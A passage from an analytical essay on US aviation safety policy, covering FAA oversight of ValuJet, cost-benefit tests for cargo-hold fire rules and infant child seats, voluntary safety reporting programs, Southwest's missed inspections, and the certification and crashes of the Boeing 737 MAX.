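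The FAA did no better. ValuJet was one of the new airlines with a high rate of incidents, and inspectors carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of it between October 1993 and the crash. But the inspector in charge of ValuJet's maintenance never completed an inspection at SabreTech. He went there in January 1996 and left after about three hours to deal with a problem at another contractor. SabreTech had its own FAA inspector, who visited every week to ten days but was also responsible for 30 other companies. In February 1996, staff at FAA headquarters recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to requalify for its certificate. Neither the airline nor the FAA's Atlanta office saw their report until after the crash.

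The FAA could act forcefully once it decided to. ValuJet stopped flying in June 1996 under an agreement with the agency and paid the agency $2 million. When the airline returned in September, it could fly up to 15 aircraft at first, down from 51.

### The rule that followed

In December 1996 the airlines' trade association announced that its members would voluntarily install smoke detectors in Class D holds. The plan covered about 2,700 aircraft at 21 airlines, according to AviationPros' *Class D to C Conversions*. This gives the self-interest argument some support, since no rule yet required the detectors. But the announcement came seven months after the crash, and the plan did not include extinguishers. The FAA thought that detectors alone would add little safety once a plane was in the air. The Saudi jet had a smoke detector in its hold, and everyone aboard still died. As of August 1997,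 the NTSB knew of no modified aircraft in service.

The FAA's rule, published in February 1998, abolished Class D for new designs and gave airlines three years to install fire detection and suppression in existing passenger aircraft. Cargo aircraft could instead have a detector and a way to shut off the air supply. The rule affected 2,991 passenger aircraft and 313 freighters, and equipment and installation cost between $13,000 and $101,000 per plane. Airlines asked for five years, arguing that a shorter deadline would take planes out of service. The FAA replied that they could do the work during routine maintenance.

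To estimate the benefit, the agency counted 19 fires in cargo holds worldwide from 1977 to 1996, over 224.5 million departures:

fires per million departures = 19 ÷ 224.5 = 0.085

share of occupants killed = 523 ÷ 1,411 = 37%

It applied these figures to future flights and valued each prevented death at $2.7 million. After discounting future amounts, it put the benefit at $230 million and the cost at $193 million.

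All 523 deaths came from three fires: the Saudi one, ValuJet, and a Gulf Air flight in 1983 on which an incendiary device killed 112 people. Repeating the FAA's calculation with different assumptions about these fires shows how much depended on each:

| Fires included | Benefit | Covers the $193 million cost? |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | $230 million | Yes |
| All except ValuJet | $187 million | No |
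| All except Gulf Air | $186 million | No |
| All except ValuJet, but treating the Nashville fire as an even chance of 126 deaths | $215 million | Yes |

The FAA's estimate gave almost no weight to the Nashville fire because nobody died, although the fire could easily have killed everyone aboard. The last row shows that if the agency had given it even half the weight of a fatal crash, the rule would have passed at the 1998 cost without the ValuJet crash. It would still have failed at a cost of $350 million.

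Some commenters objected to counting the two foreign fires. The FAA answered that such fires could also happen in the US, and that the rule would be justified even without counting them. It based the second claim partly on benefits it had not quantified, including preventing narrow escapes and protecting against a new danger from aerosol cans. Manufacturers had replaced the cans' nonflammable propellants with propane and butane for environmental reasons, and FAA tests showed that a can bursting in a burning suitcase could blow open the lining of a Class D hold.

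The 1993 cost estimate also proved less reliable than it had seemed. One major airline gave the FAA figures well below the agency's own, and competition between suppliers had lowered the price of the work. The 1998 estimate was also lower partly because it left out the cost of detectors that airlines had already promised to install.

The FAA postponed a decision on Part 135 operators because it was unsure whether the benefits would cover their costs. It dropped that part of the proposal in *Revised Standards for Cargo or Baggage Compartments in Transport Category Airplanes* (2002).

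### The duty to promote aviation

After the crash, critics said that the FAA had been too easy on ValuJet because the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the agency two conflicting jobs, promoting civil aviation and regulating its safety. An agency that wants new airlines to prosper may be reluctant to ground one. ValuJet was one of the successes of deregulation, and within days of the crash Transportation Secretary Federico Peña publicly called it safe.

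In October 1996 Congress removed promoting aviation from the FAA's duties and told the agency to treat safety and security as "the highest priorities in air commerce". The change was smaller than it sounds, because the FAA still has to encourage the development of civil aviation.

The dual role may have made the FAA slower to act against ValuJet, but the NTSB's findings point at least as much to poor organization. The Atlanta office increased its inspections, and it halted the airline's growth in February 1996. When its manager asked for more inspectors, the regional office refused because a staffing formula showed that Atlanta already had too many.

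The duty to promote aviation does not explain the decision on cargo holds very well either. The executive order that the FAA cited also applied to agencies with no industry to promote. Congress left cost-benefit tests in place in 1996, and the FAA later used one to exclude cargo pilots from its rest rules.

### Infants on laps

A four-year-old on Flight 592 had boarded as a lap child, without a seat. US rules allow this only for children under two. Everyone else must wear a belt for takeoff and landing, but an adult may hold an infant in their arms instead. A child seat is safer, and the FAA recommends one.

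The NTSB has pressed for a child-seat mandate since 1990. The year before, a United DC-10 had crashed at Sioux City with four small children on adults' laps, and one of the children died. In August 1996 the House Subcommittee on Aviation heard evidence on a bill to require child seats (*H.R. 1309, Child Safety Restraint Systems Requirement on Commercial Aircraft*, 1996), and the flight attendants' union submitted a report disputing the economic case against it. The FAA was planning such a rule in 2003 but abandoned it in 2005.

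The FAA's main objection to requiring child seats was that parents would have to buy a ticket for a child who now flies free, and some would drive instead. The argument that deregulation saved lives by making flying cheap enough to compete with driving uses the same reasoning in reverse. The FAA's *Restraint Systems on Aircraft for Children Less Than Two Years of Age* (2011) estimated that a mandate would cause 72 more transport deaths over 10 years and 115 over 15 years.

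Three pediatric researchers looked for the point at which a mandate would start to do more harm than good. Newman, Johnston and Grossman, in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated that child seats could prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in US air crashes. The mandate breaks even when

share of families who drive instead × extra road deaths per trip = air deaths prevented per trip

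They put the break-even share at 5 to 10%, according to the University of Washington's *Proposal to require child restraint seats in airlines could cause more deaths* (2003). They also calculated that if a child's round trip cost $200, each life saved would cost $1.28 billion, even if no family switched to driving. Dividing $1.28 billion by $200 gives 6.4 million round trips per life saved, or 0.16 deaths prevented per million trips. The break-even range implies that driving adds 1.6 to 3.1 deaths per million trips. If 20% of families drove, a million trips would lead to 0.3 to 0.6 extra road deaths while preventing 0.16 in the air.

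The weak point in the FAA's estimate is the share of families who would drive instead of fly, which nobody can observe before a mandate exists. The NTSB replied that earlier shifts from flying to driving had produced no clear rise in road deaths. But the FAA predicted only about seven extra deaths a year, and around 40,000 people die on US roads annually, so the national figures would not reveal the increase even if it occurred.

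The cost to parents is also disputed. Supporters of a mandate suggested that families could bring their own car seats and use empty airline seats for free, as many already did. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that few parents would buy nonrefundable tickets for themselves if a full plane might prevent them from boarding. That seems right for a strict mandate, but it does not apply to a milder proposal that Miller describes in *Tips from Other Journals*. Airlines would let parents reserve the seat beside them for free on planes that were not full, and nobody would have to change their plans.

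A mandate would cost more than it is worth even if no family switched to driving. If the rule saves one life per 6.4 million round trips and a life is valued at $14.2 million, the rule is worth its cost only if it adds less than about $2.20 to each child's trip. At $200 a trip, the cost is 90 times the benefit, and it would still exceed the benefit if the crash frequency were wrong by a factor of ten. Making airlines provide the seats for free would stop families from switching to cars, but somebody would still have to pay for any seat the airline could have sold. Using a seat that would otherwise be empty costs almost nothing, which is why Miller's proposal looks much better than a mandate.

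UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths it prevents* (2003) quotes Thomas Newman, the study's lead author, as saying that "many more lives could be saved" by spending the money on other safety measures. This is true, but most families who save $200 on a ticket will not spend it on safety. The comparison shows that a mandate would be a poor use of money, but not that the money would be better spent without one.

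The NTSB's best remaining arguments concern injuries and fairness. Turbulence can hurt an unrestrained infant on a flight that never crashes, and Rosenkrans (2011) notes in *Collective Wisdom* that a lack of data on such injuries makes policy harder to judge. The injuries would have to be very common or very serious to close a 90-fold gap. The board also holds that infants deserve the same protection as everyone else aboard. A cost-benefit test gives no weight to that principle, but applying it would defeat its purpose if it led to more deaths among the same families.

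Deborah Hersman, who then chaired the NTSB, also wanted airlines to do more without a mandate. According to Rosenkrans, she thought airlines should use their websites to ask whether a child under two is traveling, explain the options and recommend a child seat. As of 2025, the rule still allowed children under two to fly on an adult's lap.

### When weighing costs protects people

The FAA used the same kind of calculation to exclude cargo pilots from the 2011 fatigue rule. At $9.1 million a life, the value for 2012, the $10 million benefit in the agency's revised estimate equals about one death prevented. Covering the $452 million cost would require preventing about 50. Because freighters carry so few people, cargo pilots get less protection from fatigue under this test, even though it assigns their lives the same value as anyone else's.

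Child seats are the clearest case of the cost test protecting people. Families would have had to pay for the seats and could have chosen to drive instead, and driving is known to kill many people every year. Requiring the seats despite the cost would probably have led to more deaths. Cargo-hold fire equipment, by contrast, would have added little to ticket prices, so few people would have switched to driving, and refusing to require it mainly saved airlines money.

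A child-seat mandate fails the cost-benefit test by so much that no plausible crash frequency would justify it. The cargo-hold rule passed in 1998 by only 19%, and it would have failed if one fire had been left out. When the result is that close and the FAA relies on past deaths, it may not act until a disaster adds enough deaths to justify the rule. The FAA can reduce this problem by giving weight to near-disasters such as Nashville and by publishing a range of crash frequencies instead of a single estimate.

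Cargo pilots fall somewhere in between. A 45-fold gap is large, but one tired crew could close it by crashing into a crowded neighborhood and killing 50 people. Most of the people killed in the November 2025 Louisville freighter crash were on the ground, although that was not a fatigue accident. Pilots know how tired they are and can bargain over their schedules through a union, so the argument that passengers cannot judge safety is weaker in their case. People living under the flight path cannot tell how tired a crew is or bargain over its schedule.

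## Voluntary safety reporting and the fall in fatal crashes after 1998

In the decade after the ValuJet crash, the chance of being killed on a US airline flight fell by roughly four-fifths. New rules account for some of that fall, but airlines, unions and the FAA had also begun to pool safety data and agree on improvements that the law did not require. This cooperation is the strongest evidence that rules alone do not explain why flying is safe. How much it supports the self-interest argument depends on whether airlines would have cooperated without a regulator.

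### Confidential reports to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and everyone aboard died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United acted in its own interest by warning its pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines, including TWA.

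The FAA started a national reporting program in 1975, and NASA began running it in April 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that people would not trust a program run by the agency that could punish them.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send in reports. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the sender for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the sender's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original. Reports that merit fuller analysis go into a public database without identifying details.

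In return, the FAA will not fine the sender or suspend their certificate, provided that

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
- the person filed the report within 10 days.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. It says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. These totals cannot show whether flying is getting more dangerous, because people also report more when they trust the program.

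NASA sent out 36 safety alerts that month. It cannot make recipients act on them, but some do. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. The FAA, by contrast, had years of data on close calls at Washington before the 2025 collision and did not use them.

### Error reports and flight data at the airlines

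In the late 1990s the FAA began offering similar protection through programs at individual airlines. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report their own mistakes, and the FAA normally responds with training or better procedures instead of a penalty. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that landed on a taxiway in 2017 and reported it. The pilots said they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, which could have misled the next crew too.

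Airlines also analyze data recorded on ordinary flights, a practice called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. Software flags flights that went outside set limits, for example by approaching a runway too fast or too steeply. Airlines can use the data to find mistakes that the pilots never noticed, and the pilots' reports to help understand why mistakes happen.

A shared system set up in the late 2000s combines this information across companies. By 2018 it included 46 airlines, and its data came from operators accounting for 99% of US commercial airline flying. The data showed that terrain warnings sometimes went off when there was no danger, so pilots were taking them less seriously. Analysts found what was triggering the false alarms, airlines adopted two remedies, and reports of false alarms fell. A single airline looking only at its own data might have blamed the alarms on its crews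 or routes.

### How industry and government chose fixes

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission responded by setting a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. To work toward that goal, manufacturers, airlines, unions and federal agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997. CAST has one chair from industry and one from government, and its members join voluntarily.

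Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described its method in AeroSafety World (2007). The first team studied ten crashes classed as controlled flight into terrain, in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. It set out the sequence of events in each crash, listed everything that had gone wrong, and proposed and scored 106 remedies. Another team then judged whether the remedies were affordable, technically possible and achievable without lengthy rulemaking.

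A permanent group of analysts ranked the resulting projects by how much risk they would have removed from past crashes. In simplified form,

estimated risk reduction = sum of (severity of each crash × share of its risk removed) ÷ sum of severities

If ten past crashes were equally severe, a project that would have halved the risk of four of them would score 20%.

CAST's teams considered more than 900 remedies, and by 2008 its plan contained 70 projects. Most of the early projects concerned people rather than equipment. According to Duke (2003) in *Safer Skies*, a report in the pilots' union magazine, 17 of the first 23 completed projects involved training or participation by pilots, controllers, inspectors or managers. Some applied to the government itself, such as better altitude warnings from air traffic control.

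Matthews reported that the plan would cost $540 million over 13 years. CAST estimated that accidents cost an average of $90 per flight and that the plan would reduce this to $32, saving more than $670 million a year. If those figures are roughly right, airlines had been passing up precautions that would have paid for themselves many times over. A lack of data explains this better than bad motives do. A single airline has too few crashes to learn which precautions matter most, so even one that badly wants to be safe gains from other companies' data.

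Cost still limited what CAST would adopt. The top-rated remedies for loss of control in flight included systems that stop an aircraft from exceeding safe limits on speed or angle. CAST recommended these systems for new designs but judged them too expensive for existing aircraft. Duke pointed out that the existing aircraft were the ones crashing.

### Where the 83% figure comes from

CAST won the 2008 Collier Trophy, a leading aviation award, after the airlines' trade association nominated it, according to SpaceNews. The award citation credited CAST with "reducing the risk of a fatal airline accident by 83 percent", as quoted in Aviation Week's *CAE to Invest C$174 in Project Falcon*. The FAA has repeated the number ever since, usually describing it as a fall in "fatality risk" between 1998 and 2008.

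ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* defines fatality risk the same way as Barnett's death risk per flight, except that it counts crew as well as passengers. From 1987 to 2000, Part 121 airlines had 77 accidents that killed someone aboard or destroyed the aircraft. The combined death toll was equivalent to losing everyone aboard 43.9 flights out of about 118 million departures, or 3.7 per 10 million.

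Several similar percentages are in circulation, and they do not all measure the same thing:

| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | Risk removed by CAST projects by late 2007 | Estimate from past crashes |
| 74% | Risk the plan would remove by 2020 | Projection from past crashes |
| 82% | Fall in the fatal accident rate, 1996–2007 | Actual accidents, as five-year averages |
| 83% | Fall in fatality risk, 1998–2008 | The FAA does not show the calculation |

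The 82% comes from a 2008 presentation by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and is the closest published match for the 83%. It is the actual decline, whatever the cause. The 73% is an estimate of what CAST achieved, though Matthews's article at one point presents it as the actual decline.

FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) makes a similar mistake in one passage, which credits the whole 83% reduction to CAST's cooperative approach. Another passage makes a defensible claim, crediting CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

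The choice of years also makes the fall look larger. A five-year average ending in 1996 or 1998 includes the run of crashes that led to CAST's creation, and an unusually bad period is likely to be followed by a better one whatever anyone does. The final figure also depends on very few crashes. If the starting risk was 3.7 lost planes per 10 million flights and airlines made 11 million flights a year, an 83% fall would leave about 3.5 lost planes in five years. One more, such as the Colgan Air crash of February 2009, would reduce the fall to 78%.

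The improvement was nevertheless real and lasting. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over 23 years, with deaths equivalent to losing everyone aboard 13.9 planes. The yearly average fell 81%, from 3.1 such losses in the earlier period to 0.6, although the two periods both include 2000. Accidents per year only halved. The rest of the gain came from accidents becoming less deadly, as the average share of people aboard who were killed fell from 57% to 21%.

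### What else changed in those years

Terrain-warning equipment is the best-documented technical improvement. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and warns the crew of high terrain ahead. Older devices mainly measured height above the ground directly below. Studies found that the newer equipment could have prevented 95–100% of the crashes they analyzed, according to a CAST report on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) wrote that no aircraft with a working system had been in a controlled-flight-into-terrain accident.

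The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (1998) proposed requiring the equipment, and the agency issued the final rule in March 2000. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Terrain awareness and warning system* gave airlines until March 2005 to fit it to existing aircraft. CAST also lists the equipment among its completed projects, so it can be cited in support of both the regulation argument and the self-interest argument.

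But terrain warnings cannot explain most of the fall in deaths. Controlled flight into terrain accounted for 8.5 of the 43.9 lost planes from 1987 to 2000, so eliminating it would have cut the risk by about 19%. Loss of control in flight accounted for 26.4, or 60%. Even if every other type of accident had disappeared, an 83% fall would have required loss-of-control risk to drop by at least 72%.

That is a problem for CAST's supporters, because CAST had done least about loss of control. Duke wrote in 2003 that "precious few" remedies for it were in place beyond some training. Later remedies, newer aircraft with better protections, or luck may have helped. Duke also mentions better teamwork training for crews and the move of commuter airlines to Part 121. The cargo-hold rule also took full effect in 2001.

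Flying was getting safer almost everywhere. The worldwide risk of death fell from 1 in 1.3 million boardings in 1988–97 to 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007, according to MIT News. If the US risk would also have halved without CAST, the 83% fall still includes a further cut of about two-thirds from that halved level. The comparison is rough because other countries adopted some of CAST's projects and the US had less room to improve. But the fatal accident rate of large US airlines had barely changed for three decades before CAST began, so the fall is unlikely to be just the continuation of an old trend.

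Nobody can say how much of the fall is due to each project. Congress's auditors found early on, in GAO's *Safer Skies Initiative Has Taken Initial Steps to Reduce Accident Rates* (2000), that only one of the five teams then putting remedies into practice had a way to measure its results, and that fatal accidents were too rare to serve as the measure. Cooperation very probably saved lives, but the 83% fall also includes the effects of everything else that changed.

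### How voluntary the programs are

Pilots report mistakes to NASA voluntarily, but the main reward for doing so is protection from FAA penalties. That protection matters only because the FAA can punish people who break its rules.

The FAA required some of CAST's projects, while others, including many on training, went ahead without a specific mandate. GAO found that airlines began installing terrain-warning equipment before the final rule, which suggests that they saw its value, though some may have been preparing for the rule, since the FAA's proposal had been public since August 1998. The final rule then covered any airline that would otherwise have held back.

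Even there, the FAA applies some pressure. An airline can decline to adopt a particular remedy, but FAA inspectors ask whether it has considered the risks that CAST has identified, and they may inspect it more often if it has not.

Airlines can also report their own violations to the FAA through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, and they avoid a penalty if they develop a comprehensive solution. The FAA learns of problems its inspectors have missed, but the program works only if the agency makes sure that airlines solve them.

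### Southwest's overdue inspections

In 1988 a large section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 at 24,000 feet, killing one person. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights. On March 14, 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed these checks on 46 planes and told the FAA the next day. FAA policy prohibited flying such planes, but the FAA inspector who oversaw the airline's maintenance let them keep flying and encouraged Southwest to file a voluntary disclosure, which would spare it a penalty.

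The planes made 1,451 more flights over the next eight days, carrying about 145,000 people, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008). Several stopped more than once at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When Southwest did inspect the planes, it found cracks in five. The Center for Public Integrity puts the total flights in violation at more than 60,000.

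Two FAA inspectors exposed the case. One of them had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance as early as 2003, and the FAA took him off oversight duties for five months after an unsubstantiated anonymous complaint. AIN (2008) reported that in March 2008 Representative James Oberstar, chairman of the House transportation committee, blamed a "cozy relationship" between the agency and airlines. The FAA proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million and began checking compliance at other airlines. American then made its mass cancellations over the wiring in its MD-80s.

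There is strong evidence that the FAA office had been captured, meaning it served the airline it was supposed to supervise. The Inspector General described an "overly collaborative relationship". Southwest's manager for dealing with the FAA had been an FAA inspector assigned to Southwest until two weeks before he took the job, and had reported to the supervisor who let the planes fly. Southwest had violated four safety orders eight times since December 2006, yet the office kept accepting its disclosures without making sure the airline had fixed the cause. The FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with such orders since 1999.

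Crandall and Winston drew the opposite conclusion from the episode. They pointed to Southwest's clean record and wrote that no US commercial jet had crashed since November 2001. In their view, if lax enforcement did no harm, strict enforcement may add little except canceled flights and more driving. They overlooked the regional jet that crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, killing 49 people, but they were right that airline flying had become very safe.

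The lack of a crash at Southwest shows much less than they suggest. If the missed inspections had created a 1 in 100,000 risk of a crash per flight, far more than passengers would accept, there would still have been a 55% chance of no crash in 60,000 flights. At 1 in a million, the chance would have been 94%. The cracks in five of the 46 planes are better evidence because they show that the inspections were finding real defects.

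The case reflects worse on the people who ran the self-disclosure program than on the program itself. Southwest reported a violation that FAA inspectors had not caught, and without the program it might have kept quiet. Their mistake was to treat the report as a reason to let the planes fly. American's cancellations do support one of Crandall and Winston's complaints, because an agency that enforces its rules loosely for years and then strictly all at once makes compliance more disruptive than necessary.

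### A rule that requires airlines to manage their own risks

The FAA continued to rely on cooperation after 2008. In 2015 it adopted a policy of correcting honest mistakes through training and better procedures, while keeping penalties for reckless or repeated violations. The same year, it required airlines to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, acting on them and checking the results. All 70 scheduled airlines met the March 2018 deadline. In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to Part 135 operators, air tour companies and some manufacturers.

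If a plane's tail strikes the runway during takeoff, the FAA requires the airline to investigate. The airline may find that passengers were sitting too far back, and it might then have flight attendants check how passengers are spread through the cabin before departure. The FAA does not prescribe that check. It does require the airline to make one executive accountable for safety and to let employees report concerns confidentially, and its inspectors judge whether the process works.

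This partly answers the objection that airlines know more than regulators, because the airline chooses the precautions. But an airline that assesses its own risks can understate them, and the FAA has to be able to tell when that happens.

The FAA's oversight failed again at Southwest. According to an FAA investigation released by the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, the agency let the airline fly 88 used planes bought from abroad although it knew the required inspections were incomplete. The same FAA office had accepted ineligible events, including two accidents in 2019, into a voluntary disclosure program. AVweb's *DOT: The FAA Failed On Southwest Oversight* reports that the agency had accepted the airline's argument that the problems were "low safety risks". WVTF's *Transportation Department Dings Southwest Airlines for Lax Maintenance Documentation* (2020) reports that whistleblowers had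 again helped prompt the department's audit.

### Would cooperation survive without rules?

Cooperation gives regulators and airlines information they cannot get from inspections, since an inspector is unlikely to be in the cockpit when a tired crew misreads a clearance. A rule written after a crash comes too late for the people aboard, but pooled data can reveal a hazard while it is still causing only close calls.

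Some of this safety work would probably continue if the FAA stopped enforcing its rules. Analyzing flight data helps an airline protect its own planes, and CAST's cost estimates imply that airlines as a group would gain from paying for the work themselves. Crews would still need protection from their employers, but no longer from the FAA.

Self-interest is less reliable at sustaining the sharing of safety data between competitors. Airlines had good reason to want a warning system in 1974, but a government agency created one only after a crash. An airline could also use everyone else's data while withholding its own embarrassing reports, or skip an expensive remedy and rely on the industry's reputation. Airlines short of money are the most likely to do this, and their reports and compliance matter most. An industry association could expel them but not ground them.

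## The Boeing 737 MAX and letting the manufacturer check its own aircraft

The FAA decides how to respond when an airline reports its own mistakes, but it lets a manufacturer's employees make some of the decisions involved in approving aircraft. This practice drew heavy criticism after two crashes of a new Boeing jet, the 737 MAX, killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The case is awkward for both sides of the dispute, because Boeing had strong financial reasons to avoid the crashes and the FAA had approved the plane.

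### How delegation works

An airliner needs three approvals. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. When a manufacturer updates an old model, the FAA can amend the existing type certificate, and parts of the design may only have to meet older standards.

The FAA has relied on company engineers to help certify aircraft for decades. It once appointed them individually and supervised them directly. In 2005 it set up the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, which authorizes a unit inside the company and lets the company choose the unit's members. The change gave manufacturers more power over certification, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation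 and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

Boeing pays the members of its unit, whom it calls authorized representatives, but they act for the FAA when they judge whether a system meets the agency's standards. They may also issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. The FAA issues the type certificate itself, decides how much training pilots need, and can take back any task it has delegated. It therefore keeps more control over new aircraft than the government has over new cars, whose makers certify their own compliance.

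The arrangement was in trouble before the MAX entered service. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, over problems such as tools left inside aircraft and subcontractors falsifying certification records. It also found that some Boeing employees who should have represented the FAA were representing Boeing. In a settlement, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two people running its ODA unit would not advocate for the company. The payment was about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit Boeing had made between 2010 and 2015.

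In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### A promise about pilot training

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. Thousands of pilots already flew the previous version, and Boeing promised airlines that these pilots could switch to the MAX after a short course on a computer. Simulator training would have cost airlines money and taken pilots off their schedules, and some airlines had no suitable simulator.

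In December 2011, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest that would cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

The promise affected the design. The MAX's chief project engineer told the House committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the plane's speed to check the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided the question, Boeing announced that pilots would not need the training.

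Airlines know far more about aircraft than passengers do, but they did not know everything Boeing knew about the 737 MAX, which limited their ability to demand a safe design. Southwest's contract also rewarded Boeing for keeping training short. When some foreign airlines asked about simulator training in 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot opposed it and talked one of them out of it. He later wrote that he was saving the company "a sick amount of $$$$". In 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud charges over what he had told the FAA.

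### How one sensor could push the nose down

The larger engines and their position on the wing made the MAX less stable in some conditions. If the nose rose too far, the wings could stall, meaning they would no longer produce enough lift. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

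The plane had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A false reading from that sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight. If the pilots corrected it, MCAS could activate again.

An invented example shows why the single sensor mattered. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per flight of falsely showing a steep angle. Over a million flights, MCAS would activate by mistake about 10 times. If it acted only when both sensors agreed, and they failed independently, the chance would be

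1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion flights

Real sensors may share a cause of failure, such as the same faulty repair, so the gain would be smaller, though probably still very large.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

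In March 2016 the managers of the MAX program let the MCAS software move the stabilizer further at low speed, because the plane did not otherwise meet the FAA's stall requirements. The limit on each movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed.

### What the FAA was told

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. The table, based on the House committee's findings, shows what Boeing did not pass on to it.

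| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | The test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond | No sign that anyone reported the result, although at least four authorized representatives came to know of it |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to present MCAS as part of an older system, because a "new function" might need more certification work and training. A representative agrees | No sign that the representative reported the plan |
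| March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asks to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The FAA agrees. The officials responsible do not learn of the redesign until after the first crash |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raises concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings | The representative does not pass them on |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most MAXs. A representative accepts a plan to fix it in 2020 | The FAA learns of the fault after the first crash |

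The FAA provisionally approved computer-based training in August 2016, estimating that it would take about two hours. It certified the plane in March 2017.

Boeing had no legal duty to share some of the information it withheld, such as the simulator result. The committee also blamed the FAA for asking too few questions and for poor communication between its offices, which left some officials without information they needed.

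One party's staff wrote the committee report, so it should be read with some caution, but the Department of Transportation's own auditors agreed with its central point. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The process itself was therefore part of the problem, because the FAA's guidance was poorly suited to new technology in old models.

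### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. Indonesian investigators found that a Florida repair company had miscalibrated the sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electric power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the power cutoff that had saved the plane.

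A different crew flew the same plane the next morning as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The Indonesian investigation listed nine contributing factors. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the investigation concluded that Boeing set the events in motion but that the crash would not have happened without other failures.

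Days later, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions that did not name MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft and then deleted the reference. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the MAX fleet. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing changed the software.

That decision was less reckless than the forecast suggests, because the FAA expected a fix long before most of those crashes would occur. If 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of one in any three months would be about 12%. That is still an enormous risk of losing an airliner full of people by the standards of modern aviation, and pilots still lacked a full explanation of the danger.

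On March 10, 2019, three months after the forecast, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after takeoff. According to Ethiopia's interim investigation, the plane had no known technical problems beforehand. MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight, and all 157 people aboard died. China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13. The FAA's grounding lasted 20 months.

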